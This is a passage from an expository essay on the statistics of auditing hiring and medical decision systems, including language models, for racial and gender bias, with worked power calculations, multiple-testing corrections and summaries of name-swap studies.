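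*JobFair* also distinguishes two kinds of bias in scores. Level bias is a difference between the groups' average scores, and spread bias is a difference in how much the scores vary. If a model gives every file a 7 under male names, but gives half the files a 5 and half a 9 under female names, the averages are equal and there is no level bias. Yet an employer who interviews everyone with at least a 6 will see all the men and half the women, while one who requires at least an 8 will see half the women and no men. Whether spread harms a group, and which group, depends on the cutoff. Wang and colleagues consider level bias the more serious problem and found no spread bias in any of the ten models, though they compared the ranks of the three versions rather than the raw scores. The distinction disappears for single yes-or-no decisions, because equal approval rates imply equal variance.

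They divide level bias further, using ideas from labour economics. "Statistical" bias changes with the amount of other information in the file, as it would if the model were using gender as a substitute for missing information, while "taste-based" bias stays the same. When they varied the length of the résumés, they found evidence of statistical bias in only two of the ten models. For those two, a result from detailed résumés may not hold for short ones.

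Free text is harder to compare than scores. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that yes-or-no tests miss differences that appear only in open-ended responses. Ideally, they would compare the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of the responses to two versions of a prompt. Comparing the exact words is too strict, because it counts a changed pronoun as a difference. Since they have no general method for extracting this content, they compare scores from a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of answers.

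Demir and colleagues found that their reward model was itself biased, rating the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. One of their methods therefore rewrites the answers to refer to the same person and scores them under the same prompt. Even then, answers with equal scores can differ in content. A model could advise men to ask for a promotion and women to ask for flexible hours, and both answers might get the top score for quality.

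Sometimes a system should answer differently for different demographic groups, as with medical questions for which sex matters. Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail affects what a correct response must contain. A tester who uses different labels will count different outputs as biased.

### Whether race can be swapped at all

A name-swap experiment is supposed to show what would have happened to the same applicant if only their race had been different. US courts have reasoned this way too. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts how Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, supported his theory of discrimination with a ruling in which the question was whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way, all else being equal.

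In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this question rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. Experimenters cannot change a person's race, so they change a sign of it, such as a name. She thinks that this reduces race to its signs. On her view, racial categories are the product of slavery, colonisation, segregation and other social practices, and they affect what a person's other characteristics mean. For example, a degree from a little-known college may be weak evidence of ability for someone who had every opportunity, but much stronger evidence for someone whom segregation kept out of better schools. Two files that are identical except for the name would then not describe equivalent applicants.

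Kohler-Hausmann also considers discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that, like cruelty, both describes an act and evaluates it. On this account, measuring the effect of a name can't establish discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair, given what the racial categories are.

Many researchers reply that their experiments measure the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change, and that treating people worse because of their perceived race is discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research, but question whether the effect of perceiving race is equivalent to disparate treatment.

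Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, accept much of the objection but think a better causal model can meet it. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. A simple swap would compare her with men who have similar finances. They instead assume that gender affects both figures, and use a causal model to calculate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare how the bank treated women like her with how it treated men like this counterfactual man. Because they use several people on each side, they can also calculate a confidence interval. But they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the causal model, which represents an agreed view of the problem that may not be the only or correct one.

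A related approach allows some effects of race or gender and forbids others. An employer might accept that gender influences who gets a degree, and that the degree influences hiring, but forbid any direct effect of gender on the decision. A second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) discusses whether such path-specific methods could answer Kohler-Hausmann. These methods allow for the social effects of race, but someone has to decide which paths are fair, and that is the kind of moral judgement she says is unavoidable.

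I think her objection limits what a name-swap result means but doesn't make it useless. If changing the name changes the decisions, the screener is responding to names, whatever race turns out to be, and most people need little moral theory to conclude that an employer shouldn't use it. The objection weakens a finding of no difference more, because a screener that ignores names can still disadvantage a group through college rankings, as the small hiring program described earlier did.

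### Definition, population and margin

A certificate of bias therefore has to name the definition it uses, the population it covers and the margin, which is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. VeriFair, the tool by Bastani and colleagues described earlier, can't run without all three. The invented screener, with approval rates of 56% and 54%, has a ratio of about 96%, so it passes the 80% rule but would fail if the minimum were 97%.

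The study of Chilean surnames shows how much these choices matter. The researchers asked eight models to estimate the social status of people with different surnames, and seven gave significantly higher estimates for surnames associated with the elite than for common ones. Those seven are biased if bias means a stereotyped association. The models also made decisions about otherwise identical profiles, for which the researchers set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was demonstrably smaller than that margin.

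Llama 4 Maverick was a borderline case. Elite surnames raised its scores by 0.095 standard deviations (p = 0.04), so a tester who checked only whether the effect differed from zero would report bias. The estimate was just inside the margin for a negligible effect, but its confidence interval extended beyond that margin, so *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* could not conclude that the effect was negligible.

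## How many outputs a test needs, and what happens when many groups are tested

With 1,000 files per group, an audit has only about a 15% chance of detecting the invented screener's two-point gap. A tester can calculate beforehand how many files would give better odds. Researchers commonly set a 5% significance threshold and aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a gap of the size they planned for.

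### Separate batches

Suppose the tester submits n files under group A names and n different files under group B names. With true approval rates of 56% and 54%, the typical error in the observed gap, called the standard error, is

SE = √[(0.56 × 0.44 + 0.54 × 0.46)/n] = √(0.495/n)

The tester calls the gap significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences form a bell curve around the true gap, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.02 = 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

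n = 2.8² × 0.495/0.02² = 7.84 × 0.495/0.0004 ≈ 9,700

The tester needs about 9,700 files in each group, or 19,400 outputs in total. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of files, and a one-point gap would take about 38,800 per group.

Rates close to zero vary less than rates near 50%, so testing them takes fewer files. This helps in correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications. One of the best known is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in reply to 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They assigned the names at random, and résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks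 than those with Black-sounding names.

*Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020 working paper; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) reanalysed 1,112 of these jobs, each of which had received two applications with White names and two with Black names. Employers called back 9.4% of applicants with White names and 6.3% of those with Black names. At those rates, the formula gives about 1,180 applications per group. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent these jobs about 2,200 per group, more than enough to detect the gap.

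### Matched pairs

A tester can save a great deal by submitting each file under both names. A strong file will usually get approval under either name and a weak one under neither, so differences in quality between files cancel out. The tester scores each pair +1 if the screener approves only the group A version, −1 if it approves only the group B version, and 0 if the decisions match. The average score is the gap. Its variance depends almost entirely on d, the share of pairs that are discordant. The same reasoning as before gives

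n ≈ 7.84 × d/gap²

If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, with 3.9% favouring group A and 1.9% favouring group B, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.058/0.0004 ≈ 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 outputs instead of 19,400. In a typical audit of this size, about 44 pairs would favour group A and 22 group B. The significance test calculates how often 66 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly.

How much matching reduces the number of outputs needed depends on how consistently the screener treats the same file. The deterministic screener described earlier changed its decision on 10% of files, so detecting a two-point gap would take 1,960 pairs. The erratic screener, which gave every file in a group the same chance of approval, would produce discordant decisions in about half of all pairs, so a tester would need about 9,700 pairs and would gain nothing from matching. Nobody knows d beforehand, so a small pilot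 to estimate it is usually worthwhile.

### Many outputs from few files

Both formulas assume that each file or pair provides independent information. This assumption is easy to violate with a language model, because a tester can quickly generate thousands of outputs from a few files.

Suppose a tester takes 20 résumés and runs each one 500 times under each kind of name. That makes 10,000 outputs per group, but the effect of the name may differ from résumé to résumé. If that effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across résumés, the average effect in a sample of 20 has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, however many times the tester runs each one. A tester who treats all the outputs as independent will calculate a standard error of only about 0.7 points and may report a gap that came from the choice of résumés. To detect a two-point gap with 80% power, the tester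 needs at least 7.84 × 0.10²/0.02² = 196 different résumés.

A cluster is a set of observations that share a source. The usual remedy is to calculate the gap within each cluster and treat the clusters as the sample. More runs help measure the name's effect on those 20 résumés, but they can't show how the screener treats others. Rewording prompts doesn't solve the problem either if all the versions come from a few templates.

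Taking clusters into account sometimes makes an estimate more precise. Kline and Walters treat each job as a cluster and report a standard error of 0.7 points for Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap. Treating every application as independent would give about 0.8. Each of these jobs received applications with both kinds of name, so comparing applications within jobs removes the variation in how often different employers call applicants back.

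### Showing that a gap is small

A small audit can easily miss a real gap, so a developer who wants to show that a screener is unbiased needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the tester has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption.

The standard procedure consists of two tests, each with a 5% threshold. The tester tries to reject the hypothesis that group A's advantage is at least as large as the margin, then the same hypothesis about group B's advantage. Both tests must succeed, which happens when a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin on both sides.

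If the margin is five points, the tester who saw 560 and 540 approvals out of 1,000 each can't rule out a gap that large, because the 90% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of group B to 5.7 in favour of group A. With 10,000 files in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points in favour of group A, so the tester can conclude both that the screener favours group A and that the gap is smaller than five points. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the result can nearly always choose one wide enough to pass.

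Showing that a screener's gap is small usually takes more data than showing that it has a gap. If the screener has no gap, showing that its gap is below two points with 80% power takes about 10,600 files per group in separate batches. If it has a real gap of one point, the number rises to about 30,600, because the test must then distinguish one point from two instead of zero from two.

### Looking at the results early

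The calculations so far assume a single test on a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. Auditors often check the results as they arrive and stop once they find something significant. Each extra check raises the probability of a false alarm. If an auditor tests a fair screener at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%. An auditor who keeps collecting data and testing without limit will eventually get a false alarm.

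Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system treats two groups differently. In each round the auditor receives one output from each group, and the money changes by the factor

1 + λ × (output for group A − output for group B)

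An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The stake, λ, can be positive or negative, depending on which group the auditor expects to do better, but the auditor must choose it before seeing the outputs. If the two groups have equal approval rates, the average factor is 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most one in twenty. The auditor can therefore stop and declare the system unfair as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

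Suppose an auditor testing the screener with 5.8% discordant pairs stakes 0.345 of its money on group A in every round. The money is multiplied by 1.345 when the screener approves only the group A version, multiplied by 0.655 when it approves only the group B version, and unchanged when the decisions match. After 1,000 pairs with 39 of the first kind and 19 of the second, the auditor has about 34 units and would normally have stopped already. If a fair screener split the 58 discordant pairs evenly, the auditor would have about 0.03 units left.

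That stake is the best one for this screener, but a real auditor doesn't know it. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after every round using the results so far. They prove that the expected number of rounds grows roughly with one divided by the square of the gap, apart from a logarithmic factor, so this method also needs many more rounds when the gap is small.

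Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Uncorrected repeated tests sometimes found the unfairness sooner, but only with very high false alarm rates. The auditor can correct for this by using a threshold of 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the thresholds never add up to more than 5%, but this was generally slower than betting. The betting test also still works if a vendor replaces a fair model with an unfair one. In one experiment, they made this switch after 400 rounds, and the auditor's money began to grow afterwards. However, they can't guarantee detection if the groups' rates separate for a while and then come together again.

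An auditor can also use betting to test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, by subtracting the tolerance from the difference in each round. Unlike in an equivalence test, the auditor starts by assuming that the gap is within the tolerance, so if the money never reaches the threshold, the test has not shown that the assumption is true.

### Testing many groups

Suppose a tester checks a screener for a gap between groups in 36 occupations, with fresh files for each, and no gap exists in any of them. At the 5% level, the tester should still expect 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 significant results, and the probability of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. Comparing nine ethnic groups two at a time also makes 36 comparisons. The expected number of false positives is still 1.8, but the comparisons share data, so the probability of at least one is no longer exactly the same. A critic who reports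 one significant result without mentioning the other 35 tests is selecting evidence.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the tester would count a gap as significant only if its p-value were below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. But it reduces power, so to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap in an occupation, the tester would need about 20,200 files per group instead of 9,700.

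The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences the tester declares real. To limit this rate to 5%, the tester sorts the 36 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/36. The tester then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit, and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values real.

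In an invented set of results, eight of the 36 p-values are below 0.05:

| Rank (k) | p-value | Limit (0.05 × k/36) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0028 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0062 | 0.0056 | No |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0069 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.0083 | No |
| 7 | 0.0210 | 0.0097 | No |
| 8 | 0.0340 | 0.0111 | No |

The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the tester declares five differences real, including the fourth, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. The tester would declare two differences real with Bonferroni's correction and eight with no correction.

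The limits come from estimating how many false alarms to expect. If none of the 36 occupations had a gap, about 36 × t of the p-values would fall below any cutoff t by chance. If k p-values actually fall below t, false alarms should make up at most about 36 × t/k of them. That share is 5% when t = 0.05 × k/36. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones.

### Testing 108 employers

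For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. For each company, they aimed to sample 125 jobs in different counties and send eight applications to each job, four with distinctively White names and four with distinctively Black names. Sending a thousand applications to one branch would mostly have measured the habits of one hiring manager. Running 20 résumés thousands of times has the same problem.

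Companies contacted about 24% of the applicants, and the rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names. The gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after allowing for sampling error. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but its standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an audit of the market as a whole would have missed the gaps at individual companies.

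When they tested each company for bias against Black names, 31 of the 108 p-values were below 0.05. If no company had discriminated, about five would have been. To decide which of these results to trust, they used statistician John Storey's refinement of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The original procedure in effect allows for the possibility that all 108 companies are innocent, which is overcautious if many are not. Innocent companies' p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while discriminating companies' p-values should mostly be small. The number of large p-values therefore gives an upper estimate of how many companies are innocent. For example, if 20 of the 108 p-values were above 0.5, at most about 40 companies would be innocent.

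Kline and colleagues estimated that at most 39% of the companies had no gap. Using this figure in place of 100%, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, at a false discovery rate of 5%. They should expect about one of the 23 not to have discriminated (23 × 0.05 = 1.15). The 23 companies accounted for about 40% of the contacts lost to racial discrimination in the experiment. Using the same method, they identified only one company as discriminating by sex, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

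The 5% applies to the 23 companies as a set, and the company with the weakest evidence is more likely to be a false positive than the one with the strongest. The set also misses most of the companies that discriminated. If at most 39% of the 108 companies had no gap, at least 65 discriminated, and the experiment could identify only about a third of them. If each kind of name were sent to a separate batch of jobs, about 500 applications per batch would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 7.6 points or larger. Sending both kinds of name to the same jobs makes smaller gaps detectable, but a typical two-point gap is still hard to find at a single company.

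### When one employer can be accused

The problem is harder for a single workplace that has received only a few applications. Kline and Walters take the position of a regulator who must decide which employers to investigate. They assume that each job has one callback probability for applicants with White names and another for applicants with Black names, and they define discrimination as a difference between the two.

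Four applications to one employer provide very little evidence. Suppose two applicants have White names and two have Black names, and the employer ignores names and calls back two of them. Both will have White names one time in six. With five applicants of each kind and five callbacks, all five will have White names only once in 252 times. But researchers can't send many more applications per job. Kline and Walters assume that callbacks are independent, and they suspect this assumption would become less accurate with many more applications. They also note that hundreds would probably overwhelm an employer.

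They therefore add information about the other employers in the same market, which the statistician Bradley Efron calls indirect evidence. If no employer in the market discriminates, even the most suspicious pattern of callbacks must be due to chance, and if all of them do, the regulator knows that a given employer discriminates without looking at its callbacks. When only some discriminate, Bayes' rule combines the employer's own callbacks with the share of discriminating employers in the market.

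To estimate that share, they used a 2015 experiment by Nunley and colleagues, in which four applications went to each of 2,305 jobs for recent college graduates. In the model they fitted, employers discriminate against Black applicants at about 17% of jobs, where the odds of a callback are more than 50 times higher for White names. Under that model, an employer that calls back both White applicants and neither Black applicant has a 62% chance of discriminating.

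The callbacks multiply the odds of discrimination by about eight, raising the probability from 17% to 62%. With the same conduct by the employer and the same callbacks, the probability would be about 14% if only 2% of employers in the market discriminated, and about 89% if half did, assuming they discriminated just as severely.

Kline and Walters then consider a regulator who investigates only when the probability of discrimination is at least 80%. With four applications per job, this regulator would almost never accuse an innocent employer but would catch hardly any guilty ones. With ten applications, the regulator would investigate about 7.5% of the jobs where the employer discriminates and fewer than 0.2% of the others. If the White applicants had weaker résumés than the Black ones, the detection rate would rise to about 10%, and the false accusation rate would stay below 0.2%. The regulator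 could interpret those results only because an earlier experiment had measured how much résumé quality matters.

The 0.2% is the share of innocent employers who would be investigated, not the share of investigations that would be mistaken. Out of 1,000 jobs, about 170 involve discrimination and 830 don't. The regulator would correctly investigate about 13 of the 170 and miss the other 157. It would also wrongly investigate up to 1.7 of the 830, so as many as one in nine investigations could be mistaken.

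A regulator who ignored the rest of the market might do worse. Suppose the regulator sends four applications to each job and uses a 1% significance level, so that 1% of innocent employers are investigated. Kline and Walters find that this would lead to more investigations, but most would be mistaken because innocent employers far outnumber those that discriminate. The rule would be equivalent to investigating an employer once the probability that it discriminates reaches 33%.

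Avivi, Kline and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments*, found a way to collect the direct evidence with fewer applications. In simulations based on the same experiment, the researcher stops applying to jobs that hardly ever call anyone back or that call back Black applicants, which roughly halves the number of applications needed to find a given number of employers that discriminate.

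### Whether it is fair to use other employers' conduct

When a test uses indirect evidence, two employers who reply identically can receive different verdicts because their competitors behave differently. The accused can't control this and may have no way to dispute it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, for example, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 21% of the jobs that called back all four applicants discriminate by race. Those employers gave every applicant the same answer, so the estimate depends entirely on how many people they called and how other employers behaved. This probability is far too low for an investigation under the 80% rule, but it is still considerable suspicion to place on an employer whose own record contains no difference in treatment.

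There is also a good case for using this evidence. It protects employers in markets where discrimination is rare, since a suspicious pattern there is more likely to be due to chance. Without it, a regulator may accuse mostly innocent employers, as the 1% rule shows, and that doesn't seem fairer to them.

A more serious difficulty is that the probability depends on the statistical model. When Kline and Walters calculated minimum probabilities without assuming that jobs come in just two types, they found that at least 85% of the employers that called both White applicants and neither Black one discriminated against Black applicants. The two-type model gives 62%, which is below that minimum. Both figures are estimates with their own errors and assumptions, but only the 85% figure would meet the regulator's 80% standard. Kline and Walters find that the standard itself changes fairly little. If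 a regulator knows only what the experiment can establish about the market and prepares for the worst case, the best cutoff rises from 80% to 83%.

Someone must also choose which other employers to count. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 companies from the earlier experiment and published their names for the first time. It treated each comparison of two companies as a bet on which one discriminates more. A wrong answer loses four times as much as a right answer gains, so the bet is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 80%. Companies too similar to separate received the same grade. This produced three grades, with an expected 3.9% of all pairs of companies in the wrong order. Only two companies received the worst grade.

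Industry explained more than half of the variation between companies, so Kline and colleagues also produced grades that took it into account. This version had four grades, with an expected 5.6% of pairs in the wrong order. Nine companies received the worst grade, and at least seven of them had not received that grade when industry was left out. The new grades explain about 70% of the variation in racial gaps, compared with about 25% before. But a company that treats applicants well may get a worse grade because other companies in its industry have a poor record.

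How much this matters depends on what the verdict leads to. An investigation gives the employer a chance to produce records and explain them, so suspicion based partly on the market can be a reasonable basis for choosing whom to investigate. Kline and colleagues say their grades are not a legal finding that any company broke the law, but they hope employees, customers and company leaders will react to the published grades. Their reactions could harm a wrongly graded company without any investigation.

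More direct evidence best protects an accused employer, because results from the rest of the market matter less as the employer's own record grows. When Kline and colleagues used a much more cautious estimate in their 2021 study, allowing up to 58% of companies to be innocent instead of 39%, they still identified 20 companies, down from 23. They had sent about 1,000 applications to most of these companies. Testers can often submit many thousands of files to an automated screener, which makes it much easier to judge the screener on its own decisions.

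## Name-swap experiments on language models

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan gave 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 language models, enough to measure a racial gap to within about half a percentage point.

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level US job postings, sampled to match the large employers that Kline and colleagues had tested, and made up four pairs of candidates for each posting. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers gave the model one posting and one candidate at a time and required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature to 0.

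### McNemar's test on GPT-3.5-turbo

The oldest of the 14 models is GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. It approved 91% of the candidates, and 1,396 of its pairs were discordant. It approved only the candidate with the White name in 953 of those pairs and only the one with the Black name in the other 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

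McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split, using the comparison with fair coin tosses described earlier. In 1,396 tosses we would expect about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The count of 953 is nearly 14 standard deviations too high. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = (510 − 1)²/1,396 ≈ 186

(Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers.) A result is significant at the 5% level if the statistic is above 3.84. Fair coins would produce a value of 186 less than once in 10⁴¹ attempts.

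Gao and colleagues also treated the four pairs for each posting as a cluster, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points and left the conclusion unchanged.

Among the discordant pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo favours White applicants by more than two to one. If a critic had published only the 443 pairs in which it advanced a candidate with a Black name and rejected an identical one with a White name, every case would have been real, but readers would naturally have concluded that the model discriminates against White applicants. Even an honest tester who picked one discordant pair at random would have had a 32% chance of picking one of those 443.

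The gap also looks larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. In percentage points, it is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found at large employers. But those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so their gap meant about 8% fewer contacts for Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo approved roughly 92% of White names and 90% of Black names, which is about 2% fewer approvals and would easily pass the 80% rule. However, it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White names (10% against 8%).

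### Thirteen later models

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names at the 5% level, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The table gives a selection, where a positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Only White name approved | Only Black name approved | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
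| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |

With 14 models, Bonferroni's correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The results for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) are then no longer significant, which leaves seven models that significantly favour Black names. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would keep Grok's result, because its p-value is the ninth smallest and falls below the limit for that rank, 0.032, but would still drop Gemini's.

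Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave well, first overcorrected the bias in the original training text and then moved towards neutrality. But the panel contains only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so anything peculiar to that model would look like a property of its whole generation. The later models also differ a lot. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap of all, while Llama-3.3-70B, a bigger model that the same company released four months later, has a gap of only 0.16 points. The experiment also did not compare any model before and after the later training.

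These data don't show that the models with no significant gap are indifferent to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but nearly as many went in one direction as in the other. A more extreme case is GPT-oss-120b, which approved only 13% of candidates and, when it approved one, rejected the identical candidate with the other name about 45% of the time. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names, because answers at temperature 0 can vary between runs, and Gao and colleagues do not report submitting any candidate twice with the same name. Such random changes should inflate the counts in both directions about equally, so they can't easily explain a large gap.

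The comparison of men and women covered 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, although the smallest of these gaps, 0.18 points for Gemma-4-31B, isn't significant after Bonferroni correction. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, the largest gap in the whole experiment, but had no significant racial gap, so an auditor who tested it only for race would have missed the gender gap.

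### Choosing between two CVs

Some employers may want a model to compare candidates instead of judging them one at a time. Rozado (2026) tested such comparisons in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, the 22-model evaluation mentioned earlier. Each model received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, to cancel out differences between the CVs. Across 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, the models made 30,690 valid choices.

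The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. The preference was statistically significant in all 22 models after correction for multiple tests, and in every profession except carpentry. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. The difference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and alternated which label stood for the man.

The order of the CVs mattered even more. The models picked the first candidate in 63.5% of cases, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for whoever came first. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, preferred the second. So if a model picks a man over an equally qualified woman in a single output, it may only be because his CV came first.

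Rozado also asked the models to rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women again scored higher on average, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model had a significant difference after correction. If the models had picked whichever CV they would have rated higher, a difference that small would have given women about 53 or 54% of the choices, assuming ratings roughly follow a bell curve. Comparing CVs side by side therefore seems to produce a larger bias than rating them separately.

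The candidates were closely matched, since language models wrote all the CVs from similar instructions. A small preference matters most when little else separates the candidates. Rozado's figures don't show whether a woman's name would outweigh, say, three extra years of experience.

### Summaries that averages make look fair

A model can also affect hiring even when it only summarises résumés for a recruiter or another program. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 1,073 synthetic résumés for real job postings, under names typical of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary contained three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The models were told to write "they" instead of "he" or "she", and almost no summary mentioned the applicant's name.

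Across 928,568 summaries, the averages were nearly identical for all eight groups. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the largest difference was below 0.01. The differences appeared in the extremes, mainly in the fourth sentence. One measure was agency, a score from 0 to 1 for how far a sentence presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. For the same applicant for chief executive, one model wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name (agency 0.08) and "staff management" under a Black man's name (agency 0.90).

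To decide what counts as a large difference, Nghiem and colleagues ran each résumé twice under the same name, changing only the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. They set the cutoff at the difference that only 5% of these reruns exceeded. In the three open-source models, changing the name produced differences above the cutoff more often than rerunning did. In GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were close.

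They then had two models act as recruiters and score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the eight versions of an applicant received scores at least two points apart, based on summaries written by Gemma, a Google model.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini as scorer | Gemma as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 14.0% | 20.6% |
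| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the scorers read the résumés, the average scores of the eight groups differed significantly. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, they didn't. An auditor who compared averages would have flagged the first process and cleared the second, even though changing the name was more than twice as likely to move an applicant's score by two points or more in the second. As in the earlier problem, changes in both directions cancelled out in the averages. With a pass mark of 6, two versions of the same applicant received opposite decisions in about 9% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer and 10% with Gemma.

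The most worrying figures apply only to a recruiter who reads nothing but one sentence of opinion, because large disagreements were almost as rare with the whole summary as with the résumé. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the wording changed sharply with the name, it also changed sharply when Nghiem and colleagues reran the same name. The wording for most of these résumés seems to have been unstable already, and a new name was one of several things that could change it. A rejected applicant may still have a complaint, though it would be more about the erratic process than about race.

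### Pain and opioids

Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, looked for the same pattern in 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models with different settings, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations.

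Each model read medical cases in which the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some versions stated race and sex, and others gave only a name. The model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. Young and Matthews compared each of the other seven patients with the White man in the same case, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. Only 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none survived a correction that limited the false discovery rate across the whole study. (If the comparisons had been independent and no differences existed, about 69 would have fallen below 0.05. But they shared the same White male patient, so that number is only a rough guide.)

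Six comparisons remained statistically significant under a less demanding check, in which Young and Matthews applied Holm's procedure (a somewhat more powerful version of Bonferroni's) within each configuration. All six came from cases that stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men.

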